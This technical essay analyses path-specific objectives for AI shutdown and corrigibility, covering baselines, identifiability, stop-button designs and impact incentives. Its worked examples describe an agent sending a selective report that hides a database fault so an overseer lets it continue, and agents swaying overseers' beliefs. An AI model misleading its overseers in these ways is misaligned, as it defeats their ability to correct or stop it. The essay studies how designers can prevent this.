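For the state baseline, suppose a monitoring tool sends a standard summary of every job. The designer can use past records to estimate how often overseers let a job continue after such a summary, without simulating anybody. But the summary must not depend on the agent's current action. If the tool reads a log that the agent can edit, the agent can change the estimate, so the tool has to read a copy saved beforehand. Updating the rule every month from recent decisions creates a slower version of the same problem, because the agent's messages this month then affect next month's baseline.

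A provisional decision is the easiest of the three to obtain, but it goes out of date. Before learning of the fault, the overseer might have recorded a 0.95 chance of continuing. The designer also can't update the record partway through the period over which an action is scored, because the action may already have changed the overseer's mind. When Farquhar and colleagues tried all three kinds of baseline in a simulated recommender system, the policy baseline was only slightly better than the others at limiting drift in users' preferences.

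### What the default changes

Let q be the chance that the overseer lets the agent continue under the default. In the fault example, every message then scores 10q, which is 5 if the default is silence and 1 if it is a full report.

Making the full report the default doesn't encourage full reports, because the default only determines how the overseer decides in the calculation. A selective report also scores 1. If writing a report takes effort and lowers the reward for continuing to 9, the report scores 0.9 and silence scores 1, just as they scored 4.5 and 5 under the other default. The messages rank in the same order for any q above zero. A small q shrinks the differences between their scores, along with every other difference in score for how well the agent does its task.

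The default matters more when the agent makes another choice whose value depends on the overseer's decision, such as whether to write the restore script from the discussion of utility indifference. With the script, the agent earns 9 if it continues and 0 if it doesn't. Without the script, it earns 10 if it continues and −5 if it doesn't. Its scores are therefore 9q with the script and 15q − 5 without it, so it writes the script only if q is below 5/6.

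| Default | q | Score with the script | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.1 | 0.9 | −3.5 |
| Silence | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Selective report | 0.8 | 7.2 | 7 |
| Provisional decision | 0.95 | 8.55 | 9.25 |

Under the provisional decision, the agent skips the script. If it then sends a full report, the overseer stops it nine times out of ten, which leaves the database corrupted. The agent has no motive to manipulate anyone, but it prepares for a decision that its own report makes unlikely. Causal indifference avoids this problem here because it weights both instructions equally, which is equivalent to setting q = 0.5 and doubling the scores. A designer who fears an unprepared shutdown more than lost work has a reason to choose a pessimistic default.

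### When experiments can supply the number

For one message and one decision, the designer can estimate the score from ordinary data. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give a standard formula for this, which amounts to

$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_m P(M=m\mid a')\;\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid a,m\,].$$

Here Y is the reward, a is the message the agent sends, a′ is the default and M is the overseer's decision. For a selective report with silence as the default, the formula gives 10 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 5. The designer can measure the rewards by observing what the agent receives after each decision, and the probabilities by keeping the agent silent and counting how often the overseer makes each decision.

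This doesn't work for every choice of paths. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when it does in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. They call a quantity identifiable from experiments if any two models that have the same graph and give the same result for every possible experiment also give that quantity the same value. If two such models give it different values, no amount of experimental data can determine which value is right.

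Avin and colleagues call a variable a recanting witness if it lies on a kept path from the action to the outcome and a cut path also leads from it to the outcome. They prove that if a recanting witness exists, experiments cannot identify the path-specific effect. If none exists, experiments can identify it, provided that each random input in the model affects only one variable. Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem but state the condition backwards, as though the absence of a recanting witness prevented identification. Their example and conclusion fit the original theorem, and *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) also states the condition as Avin and colleagues do.

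The variable is called a "recanting witness" because it "changes its story". *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the variable as blocking the treatment's influence along one path in the calculation, but the same variable has to pass that influence on along the other path.

Avin and colleagues illustrate this with the drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Suppose we want the effect of AZT on survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. We keep pneumonia's direct effect on survival and cut its effect through antibiotics. The same patient must therefore have the pneumonia that AZT causes and take antibiotics as if AZT had not caused it, so pneumonia is a recanting witness. The corresponding question about painkillers has an answer, because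 in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers. We can cut the arrow from AZT to headaches instead, so we only need to consider the headaches patients would have without AZT.

### Why several time steps cause trouble

An agent's work usually affects its later reward and also gives the overseer something to look at. Suppose the database agent can change some settings ($A_0$), which affects the database's speed one step later ($S_1$). The overseer looks at the speed and makes a decision ($Z_2$), and the agent then receives its reward ($R_2$).

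| Arrow | Meaning | Kept or cut |
|---|---|---|
| $A_0 \to S_1$ | The settings affect the speed | Kept |
| $S_1 \to R_2$ | A fast database earns reward | Kept |
| $S_1 \to Z_2$ | The overseer judges the agent by the speed | Cut |
| $Z_2 \to R_2$ | The agent earns nothing after a shutdown | Kept |

The speed is a recanting witness because it has to take its new value when it affects the reward directly and its default value when it affects the overseer. This doesn't happen over a single time step, because each part of the state in Farquhar and colleagues' model depends on the previous step, so the cut arrows all start at the action.

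In an invented example, half of all databases are fast if the agent leaves the settings alone, which is the default, and 80% are fast if it changes them. The overseer lets the agent continue if the database is fast, and the agent earns 10 if it continues with a fast database and 0 otherwise. The path-specific score for changing the settings is then 10 times the share of databases that would be fast *both* with and without the change. The designer can measure the two percentages by experiment, but not their overlap. The overlap could be anything from 30% to 50%, so the score could be anything from 3 to 5.

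That range can affect what the agent should do. Suppose it could instead leave the settings alone and make a backup, which lowers the reward from 10 to 8. This option scores 8 × 0.5 = 4. The overlap then determines whether the objective favours the new settings or the backup. Avin and colleagues use the same kind of ambiguity in their proof. They construct two models that agree on every experiment, but the probability of a particular outcome under the path-specific intervention is 0 in one and 1/6 in the other.

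### Assumptions about two worlds at once

To get a single value, the designer has to make an assumption about how the two situations relate. One option is to assume that the new settings never slow down a database that would otherwise be fast, which makes the overlap 50% and the score exactly 5. An engineer who knows the software might be able to defend it.

The formula that Andrews and Didelez give rests on a different one, cross-world independence:

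$$Y(a,m) \perp M(a') \quad \text{for all } m.$$

In the shutdown setting, the assumption is that knowing what the overseer would have decided after silence doesn't help us predict what the agent would earn if it sent its report and the overseer's decision were m. No one can check this directly, even in principle, because the same overseer can't both receive the report and not receive it. In the database example, the assumption would require a database's speed under the new settings to be unrelated to its speed under the old ones, even though the hardware and data are the same in both cases. Andrews and Didelez point out that a variable affected by the action generally has this problem, since the same random input determines its value whether or not the action is taken, and measuring the variable doesn't remove the problem.

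They also show that the assumption can fail without any recanting witness. In an example they invented but consider plausible, a researcher asks how much knee surgery improves quality of life by increasing walking speed. A genetic marker slows people who have not had surgery and worsens the scars of people who have. The marker doesn't distort the relation between walking speed and quality of life within either group, but it links how fast someone would walk without surgery to what their quality of life would be after it.

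An overseer's cautious temperament could do the same. It might lead the overseer to shut the agent down if the agent stays silent, but if the agent reports, it might have no effect on that decision and instead lead the overseer to order extra checks that slow the agent's work. The designer's experiments would look unconfounded, but the estimated score would be wrong.

One alternative is to accept a range for the effect. Andrews and Didelez give bounds for the case in which action, intermediate variable and outcome each take two values, and these hold however badly cross-world independence fails. The gap between the bounds comes from what the data cannot determine, so a larger sample won't close it. Linear models are another exception, as Avin and colleagues note, because effects along different paths add up, but an overseer's yes-or-no decision is unlikely to fit a linear model.

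Where there is no recanting witness, a designer may be able to replace the imaginary comparison with a real one. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) splits the action into components, one for each arrow that leaves it, and shows that path-specific effects then equal the effects of ordinary interventions on those components. For a single step, the agent could do its work while another system sends the overseer the default message. Later statistical work still needs strong assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) assumes cross-world independence, the absence of certain hidden common causes, and positivity, which means that the relevant combinations actually occur. Positivity could fail here, because if overseers always stop an agent that confesses to a serious fault, there is no data on the reward it gets when it confesses and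 continues.

### Simulating the work and simulating the overseer

A direct way to learn how two situations relate is to observe the same case in both. Andrews and Didelez describe a trial that would record what happens under one condition, return everything to its earlier state, and then apply the other condition. This is rarely possible with patients, but a designer working with a database can restore a saved copy and run it again with the same random numbers.

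This is why Farquhar and colleagues can say that path-specific objectives are identifiable in simulation. A simulator's designer writes the structural functions and controls the random inputs, so the designer can compute the overlap between the two situations without making an assumption about it. In the database example, the designer would run each copy under both settings and count the ones that were fast both times.

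An overseer who has read a message can't unread it, so a simulator would have to stand in for them. It would have to reproduce how this overseer's beliefs develop under the default, together with whatever else affects both the decision to continue or stop and the agent's work. Matching how often overseers continue after each message isn't enough. The two models of the overseer described earlier gave the same four probabilities but differed on which overseers would stop the agent. If the circumstances behind that decision also affect the agent's work, the two models can give different scores. Farquhar and colleagues list the difficulty of observing psychological states among the obstacles to using their method. They note that the designer can compute the score when part of the state is hidden from the agent, but only if the designer knows that part. An overseer's beliefs are partly hidden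 from both the agent and the designer.

All three baselines remove the incentive to control the delicate state, even when they are inaccurate, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. If the designer sets q to 0.95 when the truth is 0.5, the agent still gains nothing by swaying the overseer, but its plan is no longer sensible, as with the missing script. A designer who can't simulate the overseer can therefore still use a crude baseline, but should check what the agent would do if the overseer decided differently.

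### Setting what people want

A pseudonymous writer, tailcalled, proposed a design in *Stop button* (2021) that sets the wish to stop the agent by intervention, instead of the instruction itself. The agent maximises

$$B_s + V_f.$$

B is high if someone or something presses the stop button and the agent shuts down soon afterwards. V is the agent's original utility function. We compute terms with the subscript s in a world where a human tries to press the button, and terms with the subscript f in a world where no human tries. The agent therefore has an incentive to make sure the button works when people try to use it, and to do its task when they don't. It gains nothing by changing their minds, because the calculation fixes in advance whether they try to press the button.

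Tailcalled's design resembles causal indifference, but it intervenes earlier in the causal chain, at the person. Taylor worried that under causal indifference, people would press a button, find that nothing happened and turn to other means. In the second term of tailcalled's design, nobody wants to press the button.

To compute the two terms, the agent needs a model of the world with a separate part for whether a human wants to press the button. tailcalled suggests one model for physics and another for people, connected only through people's bodies, so that a designer can swap the model of people for one in which they try to stop the agent. The replacement has to behave like real people, or the agent might learn to allow shutdown only when someone attempts it in a strange and specific way. Training would alternate between the two kinds of world, improving B in one and V in the other.

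The post lists several flaws. The agent has a reason to monitor people closely for any sign that they want to press the button, and no reason to connect its other projects to the button. In one of tailcalled's scenarios, the agent stops when told to, but its drones go on to kill everyone, and both terms stay high.

Nate Soares, the first author of *Corrigibility*, raised a different objection in the comments under *Stop button*. In training, an outside intervention sets people's wishes, whatever the agent does. In reality, people want to stop an agent *because* of what they see it doing. An agent that noticed this difference might conclude that its utility function doesn't refer to that kind of wish, and lock the doors to the button. Soares argued that guarantees from training would no longer hold in a situation so different from training. tailcalled replied that training would also include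 cases in which the agent had done something objectionable before the intervention began, so it would learn not to lock the doors in those cases either.

In a follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (2021), tailcalled accepted much of the objection for anything more complicated than a stop button. Suppose an agent orders food for a meetup. In training, people mention what they want at random times, and the agent learns to treat their remarks as evidence of a fixed preference. In reality, they object just after it suggests something. After several such objections, the agent can infer that people are reacting to it, so their remarks are no longer the kind of evidence it learned to respect. If a remark follows a suggestion by chance one time in ten, five in a row occur by chance only once in 100,000 cases, so training barely penalises a policy that changes its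 behaviour after the fifth. tailcalled still thinks that a stop button might escape the problem, because the agent shuts down before it has seen much evidence that people are reacting to it.

tailcalled rejects the obvious fix of making the simulated people react as real ones do, because the agent would then regain some control over their reactions. Farquhar and colleagues likewise require that the agent have no control over the baseline. This requirement conflicts with realism, because the overseer used for scoring must not respond to the agent, though a real overseer would.

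For a single message, a designer can satisfy both demands by letting the agent talk to a real overseer and replacing the overseer's decision only when scoring the agent. This is harder over many steps. If the real overseer stops the agent but the imputed one lets it continue, the designer has to simulate the rest of the job, and the agent trains during that part with an overseer who doesn't react to anything it does.

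## Checking for influence that remains without an incentive

Even after a designer has cut the path through the overseer's decision and chosen a baseline, the agent's messages can do harm as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to have a property they call stability.

### Stability

A delicate state is stable if influence that isn't aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. A path-specific objective removes the agent's reason to look for the right spots, which is enough to protect a puzzle box but not a box that opens whenever someone drops it.

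Computer security makes a similar distinction between accidents and attacks. A program may make its users type out a command in full before it deletes their files. This prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder, whereas a secret password helps against both. Farquhar and colleagues consider their method most useful for systems that withstand accidents but not attacks.

They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. An overseer deciding about a single job has less protection. If only the agent knows about a fault, nobody else will correct a report that leaves it out, and the overseer is equally misinformed whether or not the omission was deliberate.

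A single bad outcome from ordinary behaviour proves that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues call proving stability an open challenge. If a state is open to manipulation, some sequence of actions can harm it, and an agent might take those actions for unrelated reasons. Evidence of stability therefore has to come from observation and is a matter of degree. The earlier methods that fit their framework, such as frozen preference models, also depend on the state being stable, and Farquhar and colleagues say that nobody had previously acknowledged this.

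### A misleading report that is cheaper to write

The fault example shows how an agent can mislead without a motive to do so. Suppose the agent must send either a full report or a selective one. To write the full report, it must diagnose the fault, which lowers its reward for continuing from 10 to 9. To write the selective report, it only needs to copy the successes from its log, which lowers the reward to 9.5. The default is still silence, after which the overseer lets the agent continue half the time.

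| Report | Chance that the overseer lets the agent continue | Ordinary expected reward | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Selective | 0.8 | 7.6 | 4.75 |

The agent sends the selective report under both objectives. Under the path-specific objective, it does so only because that report takes fewer resources to produce, but the overseer reads the same text and makes the same mistake. This objective reduces the selective report's advantage from 6.7 to 0.25, so a small reward for full reports would be enough to change the agent's choice. Without that reward, an optimal agent still sends the selective report because it scores higher.

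*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that intent has the same graphical test as the incentive, so the path-specific agent does not intend to mislead anyone. This may matter for assigning blame, but it doesn't help an overseer who has let a faulty job continue.

### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

In this example, the cheaper report happens to be the misleading one. Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier proposed utility indifference, and Rebecca Gorman raised a more general objection in 2021. As Farquhar and colleagues summarise it, an agent may systematically influence a delicate variable without any incentive to do so if the variable has mutual information with the agent's utility, meaning that knowing one helps to predict the other.

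Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a mobile game that chooses each new player's opponent to maximise what the player then spends on weapons. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon decided the match, and buy it. The player's ranking of the weapons is the delicate state, so the designer scores the game's choice of opponent as though the ranking had stayed the same.

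First, suppose that the game sells a plain sword for 5 and an equally good but flashier sword for 20 (the prices are invented). The player learns that swords are useful whichever one the opponent uses. The two matches differ only in their effect on the player's ranking, so the extra spending must come from that effect. If the ranking is held fixed, the player is predicted to spend 5 after either match, and the game has no reason to choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

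Now suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to a mace ranks it higher, but also starts learning to fight with one.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Player's skill | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Both weapons equal | Sword | 5 |
| Mace | Mace better | Mace | 20 |
| Mace, with the ranking held fixed | Both weapons equal | Mace | Never observed |

To score the mace opponent, the game needs the missing value. A model that predicts purchases from the ranking gives 5, and a model that predicts them from the player's skill gives 20. Both models fit all the data. If the game has learned the second one, holding the ranking fixed has no effect, and the game still chooses the mace opponent, as it did before the designer changed the objective.

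More data may not solve this. A few players might learn to use a mace without ranking it higher, but they could be unusual in other ways. One might be an artist who buys the mace for its looks. The game would then choose everyone's opponents based on how this artist behaves.

Here the designer has the correct baseline value for the ranking, but the learned model attributes the ranking's effect to another variable that the agent can still influence. The same could happen with an overseer. Suppose a worried overseer asks many questions, which slow down the agent's work, and the designer scores the agent's speed as though its message had not affected the overseer's beliefs. If reassuring wording and a calm overseer always occur together in the training data, the model may learn to predict speed from the wording. Reassuring messages then still score higher, and the agent learns to send them.

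### The reply and the rejoinder

Everitt and colleagues, who had defined the control incentive, accepted the objection. They agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect even if it has no control incentive over it, especially when the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. But they maintained that the concept correctly identifies the agent's instrumental goals, meaning the things it would control as a means to utility. To make this clearer, they renamed it "instrumental control incentive".

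Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than this suggested. He argued that when there is mutual information, the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. If the manipulative messages score highest, for whatever reason, training will select them as reliably as it would if the agent were rewarded for manipulation, so the term "side effect" is misleading if it suggests something haphazard.

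An earlier small experiment had a similar result. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained an agent to play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but it reduces the next round's reward by one point. They trained the agent to value only the current round, so it should always defect.

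The experiment used Q-learning, with the agent acting at random a tenth of the time. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so its estimate of what cooperation earns includes points earned by its previous move. The agent therefore gave up points in the current round to benefit later rounds, although its objective gave later rounds no weight. This shows that a correlation can bring back behaviour that the objective gives no incentive for, though the experiment involved no person and no path-specific objective.

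Influence can remain even when every estimate is correct. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who is most interested in content that happens to be radicalising. A recommender that serves this user's current interests will radicalise them, even though it gains nothing from changing their views. The new name makes clear that the graphical test doesn't rule out such cases, but designers also need a way to describe and measure them.

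### Impact incentives

Carey defines the impact incentive for this purpose. It covers an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence is a means to utility or only a side effect. Let W be the variable, π′ a baseline policy, δ a measure of distance and c a positive threshold. There is an incentive to impact W if every optimal policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta\big(W^{\pi}(\epsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\epsilon)\big)\,\big] > c.$$

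Here $W^{\pi}(\epsilon)$ is the value of W under policy π when the model's random inputs are ε, and $W^{\pi'}(\epsilon)$ is its value under the baseline policy π' with the same inputs. In other words, every optimal policy moves W away from its baseline value by more than c on average.

The graphical test for an impact incentive is easier to meet than the one for an instrumental control incentive. A single-decision diagram admits an impact incentive over W if and only if the decision has a directed path to W and a directed path to a utility node, and these paths can be entirely separate. If the decision has no directed path to W, no policy can change W. If it has no directed path to a utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so optimality doesn't require any impact. If it has both, we can choose functions that copy the decision, 0 or 1, along both paths. An optimal agent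 then chooses 1, which also sets W to 1, while a baseline policy of always choosing 0 leaves W at 0.

To apply this test to a path-specific objective, we need a diagram that contains both the overseer's real decision and the score based on an imputed decision. The message still has a path to the real decision, and it has a path to the score because writing it takes effort. The diagram therefore admits an impact incentive over the overseer's decision, but not an instrumental control incentive.

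We can calculate the size of the impact using the earlier model of the overseer, with its random draw from 1 to 10. The overseer lets the agent continue on draws of 1 to 5 after silence and on draws of 1 to 8 after a selective report, so the two decisions differ on draws of 6, 7 and 8. If δ is 1 when the decisions differ and 0 when they don't, the average distance is 0.3, and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below that.

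This calculation compares the same overseer in two situations, which experiments on people can't do. Carey points out that designers can avoid this problem by comparing probability distributions instead. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and calculating it here requires only the share of overseers who let the agent continue after each message. For the selective report, the divergence from silence is about 0.19.

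### Why not penalise all influence?

Designers could penalize the agent for moving the overseer's decision away from the baseline, using what researchers call an impact measure. This would give the agent an instrumental control incentive over the decision. Carey considers such an incentive appropriate when designers know how a variable should behave and want the system to defend it. For example, they might want a recommender to stop extremist content creators from changing its users' views.

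An overseer's decision should change when the overseer learns about a fault. Compared with silence, a full report changes the decision on draws of 2 to 5. Its average distance from silence is 0.4, and the selective report's is 0.3. The full report also has the larger KL divergence from silence, at about 0.37. The penalty would therefore be larger for the honest report. Using the full report as the baseline would penalize the selective report instead, but the designer would then need to know what a full report contains.

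In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) found a similar dilemma for systems that affect people's preferences. They define an objective as creating an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Like Carey's definition, this counts side effects. They compared eight objectives that differ in which preferences they use to evaluate the system's actions.

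They class Farquhar and colleagues' method with those that use the preferences a person would have had without the system. In an example they adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. If his AI assistant encourages him, he will become a poet and come to hate it. Without the assistant, Derek would have kept his ambition, so the method rewards the assistant for encouraging him. He then rates his life at −10 for every step that he remains a poet. The assistant gets no reward for changing his preferences, but it can't fulfil his original ambition without changing them.

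Carroll and colleagues also considered an objective that forbids any change to how preferences would naturally develop. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing.

An incentive to influence a delicate state sometimes protects it. In another of their examples, clickbait attracts users now but makes them lose trust in the recommendations later. A recommender that plans ahead avoids clickbait because it has an incentive to keep that trust, but one that considers only the next click does not. The training method in *MONA* leaves later consequences to the overseer's approval, so it would prevent this kind of harm only if the overseer could foresee it. A designer who cuts a path should check whether the agent was also using it to avoid harm.

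### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on unstable preferences, using Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation draws users at random, with more loyal types more likely to appear, and a neural network picks an article type for each user. The probability of a click depends on the user type's interest in that article type. The network's reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

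Each recommendation also changes the users. User types that click become more loyal, which the designers regard as a fair result of good service. All types become more interested in whatever they see, whether they click or not. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as the delicate state and loyalty as part of the robust state.

The networks learn to predict clicks, but the pressure to change users comes mainly from a second process called population-based training, which copies the best-performing networks over the worst ones every 10 steps. A network whose users have developed predictable tastes gets more clicks, so it is less likely to be overwritten. The path-specific version scores networks for this selection as though they had not affected their users' interests. Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 steps in 20 environments and repeated it with 100 random seeds.

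The experiments used three estimates of what users' interests would have been without the recommender's influence. The fixed-state baseline used their interests at the start. The policy baseline simulated how their interests would develop if a recommender chose articles at random. The state baseline assumed that each user type's favourite kind of article became slightly more popular at each step. The experiments compared these baselines with ordinary training and with context swapping, a method by Krueger and colleagues that moves each network to a different environment at every step so that it can't benefit from changes it has made to its users.

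| Training method | Drift in interests | Accuracy | Change in loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Larger than with any path-specific baseline | Similar to the path-specific methods | Similar for all methods |
| Path-specific, three baselines | Smaller, with little difference between baselines | No meaningful loss | Similar for all methods |
| Context swapping | Small at first, larger later | Slow to improve, then better | Similar for all methods |

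They measured drift in interests by cosine distance, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers, here the starting and current interests. They measured change in loyalty by KL divergence. All three baselines added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping reduced drift early on because it slowed learning. Later it made the networks more accurate, and accurate networks show users more of what they already like, which increases drift. Krueger and colleagues had also found that context swapping didn't work well in this simulation.

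Some drift remained with every method, even when a recommender picked articles at random, because Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that users always become more interested in what they see. The drift has three sources. Showing users any article changes their interests, an accurate recommender changes them faster because it repeats topics, and selection for predictable users changes them further. A path-specific objective removes the third source but leaves the second, which is a consequence of doing the task well.

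The same reasoning applies to an overseer who relies on an agent's reports. If any report would change what the overseer believes, a better objective can remove only the part of the change that comes from the agent's incentive. We can't estimate the rest from the experiment, because its users respond by a fixed rule and its networks choose among only 10 kinds of article. An overseer can ask questions, become suspicious or consult someone else, and an agent that writes can choose among countless reports. The simulation also doesn't include a decision about whether to shut anything down. Even in the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues couldn't say how much of the drift was harmful, because they didn't know what desirable changes in users' preferences would look like.

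### What a designer can check

The random recommender suggests a simple first test. The designer picks true statements at random from the logs of jobs with known faults and sends them to one group of overseers as reports. A second group sees the complete logs. If the two groups often decide differently, the decision is unstable, because even a random selection of true statements misleads overseers. If they usually agree, this is weaker evidence that the decision is stable, because an agent under training doesn't choose its statements at random.

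The designer should then repeat the test with reports from the trained agent, and with agents of increasing ability, because a weak agent may pass a test that a stronger one would fail. In the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training shifted users more than ordinary training did only when the networks' accuracy was above 60%. Below that, it shifted them less.

The designer can also check the direction of the overseers' errors. Overseers who receive the agent's reports might let faulty jobs continue about as often as they stop sound ones. But if nearly all their mistakes are in favour of continuing, the reports are having the effect that manipulation would have, and the designer should look for the cause. Misleading reports may take less work to write than accurate ones, which the designer can test by making both take the same amount of work.

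Another possibility is that the scoring model has learned to rely on a stand-in for the overseer's decision, as in the mace example. Armstrong and Gorman note that this problem doesn't arise if a random future event sets the protected value, because such an event carries no information about anything the agent does beforehand. In a test environment, the designer could replace some of the overseer's decisions with coin flips. The data would then include every combination of report and decision, and the designer could check whether the model predicts the rewards correctly. This method doesn't work for beliefs, because nobody can assign an overseer's beliefs by coin flip after the overseer has read the report.

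The training method needs its own test. Krueger and colleagues recommend testing it in very simple environments where a learner can do better either by the intended means or by changing its own future inputs. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training passed this test, but training with population-based selection often failed it, although the measure of performance was the same. A designer who changes the training method should therefore test again for leftover influence, even if the path-specific objective stays the same.

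## Giving the agent a reason to inform the overseer

Cutting the path through the overseer's decision removes the agent's reward for informing the overseer as well as its reward for misleading them. Carey and Everitt call this a shortcoming of causal indifference, which scores the agent as if the shutdown instruction came from outside. An appendix to their paper gives a small example of the harm this can do.

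In the example, a human is equally likely to want an agent to continue or to shut down. If the agent doesn't manipulate the human, they always give the instruction that matches their wish. If it does, they may not request a shutdown even when they want one. Manipulation also earns the agent a small bonus, γ, in its task. A chatbot might earn such a bonus if flattery keeps its users talking.

Carey and Everitt's formulas for this example don't produce the stated payoffs, but consistent numbers lead to the same conclusion. Suppose manipulation suppresses half of the shutdown requests. The agent earns 1 for running when told to continue and 0 for stopping when told to stop. Causal indifference sets the instruction to each value in turn, so an obedient agent scores 1 without manipulation and 1 + γ with it. The agent therefore manipulates the human however small the bonus γ is.

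Suppose the human gains 1 if the agent runs when they want it to, and loses 4 if it runs when they want it to stop. Without manipulation, they gain an average of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. With manipulation, their average is 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.5, so they would have done better to switch the agent off at the start. The agent obeys every instruction but has no reason to make sure the instruction is right.

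The report on the fault has the same problem even without manipulation. Suppose writing a message lowers the agent's score by 0.1, whatever the overseer decides. With silence as the default, the full report, the selective report and the plea each have a path-specific score of 4.9, while silence scores 5. The agent therefore says nothing, and the overseer lets the faulty job continue half the time.

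### Allowing an effect and rewarding it

A "permitted path" can mean a path whose effects are allowed to occur or a path whose effects earn reward. The path-specific objective allows a full report to inform the overseer, but does not reward the agent for that effect.

To give the agent a motive to inform the overseer, the designer has to make the agent's score depend on the report's effect on the overseer, the report's content, or whether the overseer ends up able to decide well.

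### Rewarding effects through the overseer's beliefs

Suppose the designer draws separate nodes for what the overseer believes about the job and for the sympathy they feel towards the agent. The score then counts the message's effects through belief but not through sympathy. The designer calculates the score by combining the beliefs that the real message produces with the sympathy the overseer would have felt if the agent had sent no message.

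The table leaves out the small penalty for writing. It is based on the assumption that the plea works only through sympathy and the two reports only through belief.

| Message | Ordinary objective | Beliefs and sympathy both cut | Only sympathy cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Selective report | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Plea for sympathy | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Silence | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The plea no longer benefits the agent, but the selective report is again the best message by a wide margin. A path now runs from the message through the overseer's beliefs and decision to the score, so the agent again has an instrumental control incentive over the decision. Its score depends on how the beliefs influence the decision, and accurate beliefs about a fault make shutdown more likely.

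When a job has gone well, this objective does give the agent a reason to report fully, because good news makes the overseer more likely to let it continue. An overseer who knew this could treat an incomplete report as a sign of trouble, but only if they noticed it was incomplete. The overseer in the example lets the agent continue eight times out of ten after a selective report, so they evidently don't notice.

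### Paying for a complete answer

The designer can instead keep every path through the overseer cut and reward the agent for the content of its report. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a complete answer to the overseer's question, whatever the overseer then decides. The scores below include the 0.1 deduction for writing and assume that every sentence in the plea is true and that an empty message earns no reward.

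| Message | No payment | Payment for a complete answer | Payment for true sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Selective report | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Plea for sympathy | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Silence | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the designer rewards completeness, the full report scores highest, and any reward above 0.1 would have been enough. Under the ordinary objective, without the cut, the selective report scores 7 more than the full one, so only a reward above 7 would make the agent report the fault.

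The reward for reporting must not depend on the overseer's decision. If the designer gave it only when the overseer let the agent continue, a full report would earn the reward one time in ten. The report would then score 4.9 + 0.1 = 5, no better than silence, and the agent would again gain from being allowed to continue. The reward also shouldn't depend on how many faults the agent reports, because the agent could then earn more by creating faults.

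The result now depends on the grader, the person or system that decides whether a report earns the reward. A grader that checks only whether each sentence is true gives the full and selective reports the same score, so the agent will prefer whichever takes less effort. In the earlier case where the agent could easily write a selective report by copying successes from its log, the selective report would still be better for the agent by 0.25.

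A grader can be useful even if it often misses omissions. A reward of 1 is enough to offset that difference of 0.25 if the grader notices that the fault is missing more than a quarter of the time, and a reward of 5 is enough if it notices more than one time in twenty. But the larger reward also gives the agent more to gain from fooling the grader.

If the overseer who asked the question also grades the report, the agent can gain a motive to shape the overseer's beliefs. Suppose the overseer judges a full report to be complete 70% of the time, because an account of a fault raises further questions, and a polished selective report 90% of the time. The full report then scores 4.9 + 0.7 = 5.6 and the selective one scores 5.8. The reward for reporting has created a new path to a higher score through the overseer's beliefs, and the designer can't cut this path without making that reward independent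 of the report.

A separate grader with its own copy of the job's records is a better choice. The agent could still gain by misleading this grader, but the grader can compare the report with the records before rewarding the agent, and its mistakes don't directly keep a faulty job running. In training, the designer can also plant faults so that the grader can check whether the report mentions them.

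### Requiring a vigilant overseer

Carey and Everitt instead require the agent to behave so that the overseer requests shutdown when it is needed. As before, H = 0 means that the overseer requests shutdown. S = 0 means that the agent has shut down, along with any agents it has created. U is the human's utility, with 0 as the neutral level, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility they would get if the agent shut down. The overseer's information when deciding is $pa^H$. For an agent with policy π, the definitions are as follows.

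- **Vigilance:** the overseer requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, continuing is expected to be worse than stopping:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0.$$

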